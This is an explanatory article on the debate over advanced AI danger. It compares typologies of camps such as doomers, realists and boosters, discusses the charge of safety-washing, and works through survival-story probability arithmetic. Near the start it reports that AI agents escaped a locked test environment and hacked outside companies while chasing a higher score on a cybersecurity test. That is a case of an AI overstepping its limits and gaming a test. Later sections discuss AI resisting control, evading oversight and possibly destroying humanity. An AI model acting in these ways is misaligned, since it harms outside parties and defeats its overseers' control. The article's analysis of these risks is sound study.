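# Positions on the danger of advanced AI, and the charge that AI safety is used as cover

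## The dispute and its basic terms

Researchers, company executives, officials and critics disagree about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could become and what should be done in response. Commentators have drawn up typologies that sort the positions by stated criteria, usually into three types: people who dismiss the danger, people who want to make AI safer step by step while its development continues, and people who want development to pause or stop. In a separate literature, writers examine whether safety work restrains the companies that build AI or helps them to go on building. Critics use the term safety-washing when a company presents its work as making AI safer but the work does not do so, or does far less than claimed.

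### Terms

The dispute concerns general-purpose AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, define this as models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general models of its time. Well-known examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A California statute enacted in September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Few organisations can afford to work at that scale. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of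 US dollars, which is one reason questions about money and investors often come up in arguments about safety.

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whatever its aims. They are uneven, or "jagged" in the jargon. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that match experts on graduate-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned.

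Capability and alignment can vary separately, as an incident in July 2026 illustrates. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its agents (models equipped with software that lets them plan and act on a computer) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers the economic damage minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worries that a group of agents no worse aligned than these but more capable could have caused a catastrophe.

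Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent catastrophe. People often use "catastrophic" to mean the same thing, but a catastrophic risk need not be existential. The Californian statute, as AGORA gives it, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be hundreds of times the statute's damage threshold, but it would not threaten human survival.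 Two people who both say that AI poses catastrophic risks may therefore have very different harms in mind.

The terms themselves are disputed. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a paper on the hostility between people who study AI's present social harms and people who fear a loss of control over it, criticizes nearly all the common labels. It argues that reserving "safety" for the risk of extinction implies that a biased system is not a safety problem for the people it harms. "Alignment" can be a euphemism for harms that deserve a blunter name. "Ethics" is a poor label for only one side, since some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are concerned mainly with the distant future.

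### How developers train a model

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a set of simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. Programmers write a training procedure that adjusts these strengths, called weights, and the model's behaviour results from that adjustment rather than from rules the programmers wrote.

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to correct its errors. A language model is trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but which developers have not yet adapted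 to any particular use.

In post-training, developers train the base model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases rewards on people's judgements, and so trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. For mathematics and computer code, where a program can check answers, developers can reward correctness directly.

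RLHF and related post-training methods are among the main tools of practical alignment, but post-training has also produced much of the recent growth in capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. A developer who works on post-training may therefore be making a model better behaved, more capable, or both, and an outsider cannot always tell which.

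### Builders who warn

Unusually for a dispute about a dangerous technology, people who say that AI could end in catastrophe founded or joined several of the leading companies and still work there. Amodei left OpenAI with colleagues to start Anthropic because, as he told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, they did not feel that the leadership was "taking these things seriously". Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI and runs it, said after the July break-in that the world may have to pace AI development to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities. Axios calls him a leading proponent of acceleration.

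The worry extends beyond chief executives. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports on a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories include senior executives at those companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces its wording. The statement describes a real risk that development will accelerate past anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

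Some developers build AI despite believing it could be catastrophic. Their justification, as Amodei (2026) gives it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, so a careful company can leave the world safer than it would be without that company. Others look at the incentives. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* lists what technology companies gain from talk of existential risk: influence over regulation, prestige that helps with recruitment, and investment, because a technology that could end the world must be powerful. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) points out that Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a possible public share offering when its chief executive called for slower progress.

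The main dates are these:

- December 2015: Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory.
- 2021: Amodei and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, calls in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.
- November 2023: Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England.
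- July 2026: OpenAI discloses its agents' break-ins on the 21st, and a week later more than 1,200 AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- September 2026: Amodei calls on the industry to slow the improvement of capabilities, and Altman and Musk voice support.

### Three questions that people run together

The dispute involves three questions: how large the danger from advanced AI is, what companies and governments should do about it, and whether the people who say they are dealing with it deserve to be believed. Much writing on AI answers one of these questions but is mistaken for an answer to another.

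Alberto Romero (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes a spectrum of responses to Amodei's September essay, from calling it a marketing ploy ahead of the share offering to complaining that pacing falls far short and that humanity must stop the technology entirely. These responses concern different questions, so they don't really form a single spectrum. Calling the essay a ploy is a judgment about Amodei's motives, and it leaves open whether AI is dangerous and whether slowing down would help. Someone who demands a full stop is judging the remedy, and may think Amodei sincere. The governments' replies that Romero collects differ in the same way. President Trump rejected the remedy, a slowdown, because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* questioned Amodei's motives, seeing an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

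In practice, a person's estimate of the danger influences their other views in the dispute. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* contrasts those who fear uncontrollable AI with the ethics camp, the researchers and critics who put present harms such as bias, surveillance and the abuse of workers before hypothetical catastrophe. On this account, the two sides arguably differ mainly over how likely uncontrollable AI is. That difference leads to others over how to divide resources, what regulation is proportionate, and how far to presume good faith in someone who raises the alarm. This is a believable description of how people form their opinions, since anyone who thinks the risk negligible will look for another explanation when a company warns of it, and commercial interest is an obvious one. But the danger and a company's sincerity can't be inferred from each other, because a company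 can profit from a true warning, and a sincere company can be mistaken about the danger or bad at reducing it.

Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, address all three questions in a single paragraph. They observe that many researchers who warn of doom are "proceeding full steam ahead" with developing AI, and say this shows how unrealistic a pause is. They add the roboticist Rodney Brooks's opinion that existential dangers will not be sudden and will leave time to change course, and then ask readers not to let apocalyptic scenarios "strategically distract" from nearer concerns. The observation about researchers is fair, but it is less clear what it proves. It might mean, as Schneier and Sanders take it, that nobody could enforce a pause. It might mean that each researcher would stop if the rest had to stop as well, which is roughly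 what the signatories of 2026 say about their employers. That would be a reason for a binding rule. It might also mean that some of the researchers do not believe their own warnings.

People who agree on the size of the danger can still disagree about the remedy. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Two officials can disagree because one is more worried about acting too early. Amodei, for example, has called the risks serious for years, but he writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during it. He now thinks that an extra year or two would be well spent. He also thinks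 the danger is nearer than he did before, but his argument against the earlier pause is based on how useful it would have been for research.

Typologies mostly sort people by their views on the danger (how likely or how near they think catastrophe is) and the remedy (whether they want companies to carry on, slow down or stop). The safety-washing critique is about whether people believe what they say about the danger. Anyone who defines a type partly by motive, for example as people who talk up the danger to sell the product, assumes an answer to that question before looking at any evidence.

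Believing a company about safety involves judging whether its statements are true, whether it makes them sincerely, and whether its safety measures work. The Californian statute, in AGORA's copy, forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A court applying this rule would not have to ask whether the safety measures do much good. A company could describe a weak safeguard accurately and sincerely, comply with this prohibition, and still leave the public with a model hardly safer than before.

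## Typologies that sort people into camps

Most typologies of the AI dispute are lists of camps, with well-known people assigned to each and an explanation of what the members share. Some writers group people by how likely they think catastrophe is. Others group them by the harm they fear, the policy they want, or their interests and ideology. The same person can therefore be grouped with very different people depending on the writer.

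### Camps defined by probability or by harm

*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post published after the release of GPT-4, divides experts mainly by their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, known informally as P(doom). Doomers think catastrophe is almost certain, and often put the probability above 95 or even 99 per cent. Worriers give estimates from below 0.1 per cent to above 90 per cent. Dismissers think the risk should play no part in policy.

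The camps depend less on probability estimates than they seem to. Worriers include both people who put the risk at 0.1 per cent and people who put it at 90 per cent. Dismissers include people who accept that the problem may be big but dislike every proposed solution, and even some who would not much mind AI replacing humanity. A dismisser therefore differs from a mild worrier mainly over whether the risk should count in policy.

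The writer also says most doomers believe that intelligence has a "secret sauce" that a system either has or lacks. On this theory, an AI that acquired it would surpass humans almost at once, and alignment methods that worked on earlier systems would fail. The writer's two examples are Connor Leahy and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. A commenter objected that Leahy is worried precisely because he thinks there is no secret sauce left to find. The writer conceded the point and now accepts that people can also become doomers because they believe human-level AI is very close.

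In *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, Adam David Long sorts people into three camps by what they worry about most. Doomers fear the end of the world, realists fear what powerful humans will do with AI, and boosters fear that panic and over-regulation will deprive humanity of AI's benefits. His boosters include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The realists differ over which powerful humans they fear. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, worries about large technology companies, while Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind worry about foreign enemies of the United States, notably China.

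An older typology has only two camps, the ethics camp and the people who fear uncontrollable AI. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the stereotypes of these camps Ethics and Alignment. (The paper is a September 2024 revision of *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI*.) The stereotypical Ethics researcher thinks the problems are social, AI is overhyped and developers are responsible for what they build. The stereotypical Alignment researcher thinks the problems are technical, the hype is justified, and competition and geopolitics partly determine the future, whatever developers choose. This researcher also draws on effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with the resources available.

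Bristow and colleagues describe the two stereotypes in order to debunk them, but they do find real differences between the groups. The two disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Alignment research also tends to serve the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics research gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. But both groups doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies. Many people fit neither stereotype, including some open-source developers, security professionals, investors and regulators. Both the political left and the right include people who believe in the risk of uncontrollable AI and people who doubt it.

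### Camps defined by policy

The Society Library, an organisation that maps public debates, lists answers to the question of what to do. A user of OpenAI's community forum reproduced the list as *Eleven Positions with Respect to AI*. Two of the positions accept development without special limits, either as fast and openly as possible or at whatever pace demand and markets set. Four attach conditions:

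- guidelines, restrictions or regulations;
- a slowdown beyond certain capabilities;
- a pause beyond certain capabilities, to find out how to make AI safe;
- no slowdown, provided that safety and alignment keep up.

A seventh position is an immediate ban on development beyond certain capabilities, which its supporters want because they see no safe way to proceed. The remaining four are to study and consult more, to prepare for the consequences because control will probably fail, to prepare to integrate AI without taking a view on control, and to wait and see. One person can hold several of these positions, for example by supporting a pause followed by regulation.

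Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) describes a spectrum of views. Accelerationists, at one end, want to expand AI's capabilities as quickly as possible. Doomers, at the other, think AI development is all but certain to cause extinction unless somebody radically constrains it. Anthropic falls between them, and OpenAI, Meta and Google lean towards the accelerationists. But one end of the spectrum is a policy and the other is largely a forecast, so someone can favour acceleration while accepting that extinction is possible. Vox also quotes an early accelerationist manifesto that describes the possible extinction of humans as a fork in evolution that nobody should fear.

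*Doomers and boosters*, a news guide published by The Standard in September 2026, makes much the same division, with two opposing camps and cautious large companies in between.

### Camps defined by interests and community

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier and Sanders try to infer people's motives from their vocabulary. Doomsayers talk about safety, reformers about ethics or integrity, and warriors about national security and competition. This splits Long's realists into critics of technology companies, who become reformers, and people who fear China, who become warriors. The scheme has no separate camp for boosters. It puts Reid Hoffman, an investor whom Long counts as a booster, among the warriors, along with Altman and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Schneier and Sanders write that some warriors have genuine security concerns and others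 just want money, so even within their own scheme, vocabulary is an unreliable guide to motive.

Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, originally a talk for journalists new to AI, looks for communities. Members of a tribe see AI as more than a new product or a day job, share core beliefs, feel some camaraderie, and have common infrastructure such as events, funders or forums. He finds five tribes:

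- AI safety, which grew out of LessWrong and effective altruism;
- Ethics & Bias, which he thinks has merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI that he calls "Bluesky AI";
- effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that emerged in late 2022;
- the Tech Right, which wants the United States to accelerate AI and opposes regulation;
- the MAGA base, President Trump's populist supporters, who distrust large technology companies.

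Justen leaves out influential opinions that have no community behind them. For example, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a transformative but normal technology, like electricity. Their essay became a standard point of comparison, but nobody holds conferences or lobbies for this view. Justen also leaves out "China hawks" because rival tribes use the goal of beating China to argue for opposite policies. AI safety advocates would deny China advanced chips, whereas the Tech Right would sell them liberally to keep the world using American technology.

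NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide by Katie McQue, likewise separates the tech right from the populist right. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* compares AI to a car speeding towards a foggy bend. In this analogy, rationalists, the community around LessWrong, have studied the map and say there is a precipice. Effective altruists believe them and pay for the brakes, while accelerationists think the precipice is made up. The first two groups share a forecast but differ in what they do about it, and the typology leaves out critics of AI's present harms.

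| Scheme | Types | Main axis | What else comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* | Doomers, worriers, dismissers | Probability of catastrophe | Whether the risk should count in policy |
| *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* | Doomers, realists, boosters | Kind of harm feared | How soon powerful AI will arrive |
| Ethics against Alignment, as Bristow and colleagues describe it | Two stereotypes | Kind of harm feared | Probability, values, academic background |
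| *Eleven Positions with Respect to AI* | Eleven positions | Preferred policy | Some reasons for the policy |
| Vox | A line from accelerationists to doomers | Preferred policy | Probability of catastrophe |
| *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors | Interests and ideology | Kind of harm feared |
| Justen | Five tribes | Interests and ideology | Shared institutions and funding |

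### Two camps against one

Long also makes a claim about how his camps line up. On almost every important issue, he argues, two of them oppose the third, and the question decides which one stands alone:

- Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks and that boosters harm society by playing them down.
- Realists and boosters agree that existential risk should not be a big worry now and that doomers harm society by dwelling on it.
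- Boosters and doomers agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, may be only a few years away, and that realists harm society by refusing to admit it.

His main example is the 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Long found both LeCun and Mitchell persuasive but could not reconcile their arguments. LeCun expected great benefits and treated the dangers as technical problems for engineers to solve. Mitchell doubted that AI could pose an existential threat in the near term, and considered job losses and disinformation more important. Long concluded that LeCun was a booster and Mitchell a realist.

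He then imagines debates on other motions. Boosters would defend a motion that over-regulation threatens humanity more than under-regulation, and the other two camps would oppose it. Only realists would oppose a motion that something like AGI will arrive within five years.

Part of this claim is true by arithmetic, because when three camps each give one answer to a yes-or-no question, either all three agree or two oppose one. The claim is informative only if the members of each camp agree with one another and each camp is the lone dissenter on some questions. If boosters were always the lone dissenters, the debate would have only two sides.

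The claim about AGI does worst on this test. A commenter on Long's post pointed out that LeCun calls language models an off-ramp on the road to AI and says no machine is yet as smart as a cat. LeCun is one of the best-known boosters, but on this question he sides with the realists. By contrast, internetofbugs suggests in *AI Doomer Doublethink* that accelerationists and doomers may be a single camp.

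Camps that give the same answer may also have little else in common. Long expects realists to welcome the European Union's AI Act as a start on problems such as invasion of privacy. Boosters would reject it for stifling innovation, and doomers would reject it for missing the main risk. Both would vote against the Act but want opposite things in its place. Long thinks the camps may never cooperate.

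A 2025 vote fits Long's pattern better. Justen recounts that the Tech Right tried to pass a moratorium that would have punished US states for regulating AI. Steve Bannon, the populist commentator, and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed it alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and it failed by 99 votes to 1. No other camp backed the boosters, as Long would predict. But he has no camp for Bannon's followers, who worry about jobs, child safety, and family and religious values.

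### Hard cases

Mitchell is hard to place in several of these schemes. After the Munk Debate, Long came across an interview in which she acknowledged that existential risk was possible but ranked it below other problems. His own scheme can still place her, because it sorts people by what they worry about most. *Three camps* places her less clearly. Even a tiny probability is enough to make someone a worrier, but its dismissers include people who say that talk of extinction distracts from current harms, and a researcher can easily believe both. The two-camp picture would class her as an Ethics researcher and so attribute to her the view that uncontrollable AI is impossible or negligibly likely, which is stronger than what she said. She has no clear place on Vox's line either, since a person can rank extinction low without wanting AI development to speed up.

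Chief executives who warn about AI while building it are harder to classify. Schneier and Sanders put Altman among the warriors. *An AI Realist Manifesto* puts him among the builders eager to push AI forward, while The Standard places him in the cautious middle. In the discussion of *Three camps*, a reader asked who could be a worrier and still favour pushing ahead, and somebody answered, "Arguably Sam Altman?" When a commenter pointed out that Long had omitted the company leaders, Long suggested that there might be two kinds of booster: those who think existential risk is unlikely, and those who think it is real but expect to solve it.

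The same commenter identified the missing factor, a view on how hard the danger is to prevent. Judging by their public statements, Altman and Yudkowsky roughly agree on how dangerous AI is and disagree mainly on whether anyone can make it safe in time. Sorting people only by how dangerous they think AI is will group the two together, while sorting only by preferred policy will hide what they agree on. The Standard makes the first mistake by counting Amodei as a doomer along with Yudkowsky, though according to Vox, Yudkowsky believes that Amodei's company will probably get everyone killed.

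Justen does better here because his tribes can include people who openly disagree. He describes Anthropic as a source of conflict within AI safety. Some members see a hypocrite that advances a technology it calls dangerous, a company that "can't quite bring itself to slow down", as the subtitle of *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (Wong, 2026) puts it. Others see a cautious developer that can study the most advanced models, set standards its rivals feel pressure to match, and warn governments if something goes wrong.

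The third hard case is an ethics critic who wants development halted because of its effects on workers, the environment and people whom biased systems misjudge, and who regards extinction as a distraction. The closest match in Justen's typology is Bluesky AI, whose members he describes as largely opposed to AI in its current form and more hostile to AI products than many people who fear that AI will end the world. In *Three camps* this critic is a dismisser, along with people who oppose any government intervention on principle. Schneier and Sanders would call the critic a reformer, but they say reformers want responsible AI, public education and human control, all of which assume that development continues. On Vox's line, the critic's preferred policy belongs at the doomer end, although their forecast is close to that of the accelerationists.

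In the Society Library's list, the critic fits the position favoring a ban only if "no safe way to proceed" covers harm to workers as well as catastrophe. The division into two camps describes the critic's concerns correctly but can mislead readers about the remedy. Ethics researchers attacked the 2023 open letter calling for a pause because, Bristow and colleagues report, it gave speculative risks too much attention and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. A reader who knew only that they attacked the letter could easily conclude that they opposed a pause.

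### Objections to sorting people, and a defence

Several of these failures happen because the schemes describe people when they should describe positions. Long accepted this criticism. When a friend who had read his draft asked which box Long himself was in, he realised that it depended on the day. People also change their minds. Justen recalls that in about 1998 Yudkowsky declared that reaching the technological singularity as fast as possible was the interim meaning of life. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. He later took the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025. A list of positions such as the Society Library's does not go out of date in this way, but it can't show who is arguing with whom.

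The labels are also a problem, especially "doomer". Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, points out that few people who raise safety concerns are saying humanity is doomed. Nobody calls a supporter of utility regulation an "electricity doomer". The word also means different things in different typologies. In *Three camps* a doomer thinks catastrophe almost certain, while The Standard applies the word to almost any prominent person who warns of it. "Realist" is too flattering, because it implies that everyone else is unrealistic. When a commenter objected, Long replied that he had wanted a short, inoffensive word and had chosen the least bad one he could find.

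The people who draw up these typologies often belong to one of the camps. Schneier and Sanders write of the reformers, "We agree with this group". *An AI Realist Manifesto* is subtitled "Neither Doomer nor Foomer, but a third more reasonable thing". Others have financial ties, which they disclose. Justen works at a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the main backers of the AI safety tribe he describes. Part of Vox receives money from a foundation whose major funder was an early investor in Anthropic, and Vox's parent company has a partnership with OpenAI.

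These loyalties are a reason to read the descriptions carefully, but they are weak evidence against the categories. Schneier and Sanders openly take sides, yet their distinction between reformers and warriors is more precise than Long's single camp of realists. Long was unsure which camp he belonged to but still gave one group a flattering name. A better test is whether a camp's members would accept the description of their views.

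Bristow and colleagues worry more generally that sorting people into camps makes the conflict worse. Political scientists regard the division of opinions into exclusive groups as a risk factor for destructive conflict, and the paper cites climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic as disputes in which polarisation damaged the collective response. The parallel is plausible, though it doesn't show how much harm the labels have done in the AI dispute. The paper recommends "surprising validators" as a remedy, meaning people who say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own, such as an ethics researcher who admits that some of the excitement about AI is justified.

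Long defends a coarse scheme by saying he wanted something he could explain to friends and relatives. Using fewer groups risks oversimplifying, but more groups are harder to remember, and the number grows quickly. Four yes-or-no questions, about probability, present harms, policy and how hard the danger is to prevent, already give 16 combinations. Andreotti makes the related argument that maps of positions in general slow the reflex to choose a side before understanding the disagreement. Three camps are enough to explain to someone watching the Munk Debate why LeCun and Mitchell argued for the same side and seemed to contradict each other. The viewer would still have to ask about policy to find out what either of them wants a government to do.

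## Typologies that sort beliefs

Other typologies start from an argument that AI will destroy humanity and classify people by the step they reject. This requires no camps or labels, and it shows what each person would have to be wrong about for the catastrophe to happen.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" has a broad meaning here. It covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not cover a future in which AI governs but leaves people largely free in their personal lives. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways this could happen, which they call survival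 stories:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable it.

### The challenge to each story

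Cappelen and colleagues argue against relying on a technical plateau to keep humanity safe, because AI systems may soon help to improve AI, which could speed up progress enormously. They add that AI may not need superhuman intelligence to be dangerous, since millions of systems of roughly human ability could threaten humanity if they ran much of its economy and weapons. They accept that current methods may stall, but think this matters more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years, the period they have in mind.

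That period also makes a cultural plateau hard to achieve. Governments would have to agree that the danger is real, give up the benefits of more powerful AI, trust their rivals to do the same, and maintain the ban for millennia.

The alignment story does not require AI to share human values. Indifference would be enough, for example if AI cared only about mathematics or left to explore space. But developers want AI that works for them, so if one system left, they would build another that they could use. A useful AI would promote some people's interests against others', because companies employ workers to do that. Whatever its ultimate goals, it might also compete with people for resources and resist their control. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that RLHF can prevent this.

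Oversight depends on fallible things such as human operators and shutdown switches, and small risks add up. If oversight had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one disaster over a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. AI could help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect AI's dangers and the safeguards against them to advance at uneven rates, and enough periods in which the dangers are ahead would eventually be fatal. They also expect developers to respond to safe systems by building more powerful ones.

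This objection is much weaker over shorter periods. The same 0.1 per cent a year adds up to only about 1 per cent over a decade, so someone worried mainly about the next ten or twenty years can reasonably have more confidence in oversight than Cappelen and colleagues do.

### The arithmetic of survival

Humanity is destroyed only if every story fails. The probability of destruction is therefore a product:

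P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails. The table below gives five of their illustrations and adds a case in which every story has an 80 per cent chance. Each story's percentage is its chance of success if the earlier stories have failed.

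| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| 80 per cent for each | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.16% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

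These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and show how moderate disagreements about the stories lead to enormous disagreements about the outcome. The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely as the pessimist does, but their estimates of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561.

Cappelen and colleagues draw one conclusion about the real world, that the risk is significant, say at least 5 per cent. To get below that figure, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance must also give alignment and oversight together at least a 75 per cent chance. The arithmetic is right, but whether 75 per cent is too confident depends on how convincing the challenges to alignment and oversight are.

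The result also depends on the number of stories. A person who answers "fifty-fifty" to every question about the future gets 6.25 per cent from four stories, 12.5 per cent from three and about 3 per cent from five. Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could add a category for other survival stories. Estimates made in near-total ignorance therefore partly depend on how someone divides the possibilities.

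### When the stories fail together

The formula uses the chance that oversight works given that no technical barrier appeared, no ban held, and the systems under supervision have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity. Monitoring that works on today's models might do much worse against such systems. Suppose someone gives oversight a 50 per cent chance in general but only 20 per cent in that situation. If the other three stories stay at 50 per cent, the risk is 10 per cent rather than 6.25 per cent.

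In the extreme case, whatever makes one story fail makes them all fail, so four stories are no better than one. If each had an 80 per cent chance of success, the risk of destruction would be 20 per cent, 125 times the figure in the table.

Engineers use defence in depth, stacking several protections so that the system stays safe if one fails. How much this helps depends on how independent the failures are. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten protections that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of those conditions.

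Their analysis is theoretical, and the techniques belong mostly to the alignment story, so it is not direct evidence that a ban and oversight would fail together. But one of their conditions, an unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", would plausibly affect several stories. The tax is what must be given up to make a system safe, often including some performance. A government or company that refuses to accept less capable AI will probably neglect alignment and oversight and oppose a ban.

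Failures can also offset one another. A misaligned system might cause an accident that persuades governments to ban further development, and Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban. Safety research could therefore make a ban less likely by preventing accidents. In their example, safety technology stops a powerful AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster, governments don't ban further development, and in 2040 a stronger system bypasses the same technology and destroys humanity.

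Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to turn accidents and near misses into support for a ban. They do not conclude that researchers should let accidents happen, since preventing a particular accident spares the victims and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. Accident leveraging could be hard, since neither Altman nor Amodei responded to the July 2026 break-ins by asking for a ban.

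### Häggström's three routes

In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes three main ways to avoid an AI apocalypse. A technical obstacle could halt progress before AI can overpower humanity. Alignment could turn out to be much easier than expected, or happen by default. Or people could stop the race and enforce a moratorium, indefinitely or until developers can guarantee that proceeding is safe. He thinks all three are plausible enough to take seriously.

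Häggström acknowledges that these categories overlap. For example, a technical obstacle might delay superintelligence until 2070, giving researchers time to solve a moderately hard alignment problem. He counts this as a mixture of his first two routes. Under the definitions in *AI Survival Stories*, it counts only as alignment, because powerful AI eventually arrives. Häggström has no separate category for oversight.

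He uses the scheme mainly to challenge opponents of a moratorium. He thinks they are implicitly so confident in a technical obstacle or easy alignment that they see no need to work for the third route. He is unwilling to bet humanity's future on either, and asks them to state and explain their probabilities.

The request is reasonable, but not every opponent is making this bet. Häggström himself mentions one exception, people who think a moratorium is impossible, and dismisses their view as fatalism. They deserve a better answer, because rival states would struggle to agree on a ban and keep it. Someone who relies on oversight, or who thinks a moratorium would increase the danger by favouring less careful developers, can also consistently oppose one while doubting that either of the first two routes will work. Häggström's argument is more persuasive against opponents who are confident that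 humanity will survive, since they must be relying on something and should be able to say what it is.

### Where the three stances fit

Dismissal, gradualist safety and pause proposals correspond roughly to different survival stories, but each fits imperfectly.

People who dismiss the danger usually expect a technical plateau. Some instead expect alignment by default, because they see AI as a tool that will never have its own goals. Häggström's scheme also includes both views. But people can also dismiss the danger as too distant to guide policy. Someone who thinks AI will destroy humanity in 500 years accepts both premises of the argument in *AI Survival Stories*, but may still see no reason to act now. Others distrust abstract arguments about systems that nobody has built, and would decline to debate the premises or put a probability on any of the stories.

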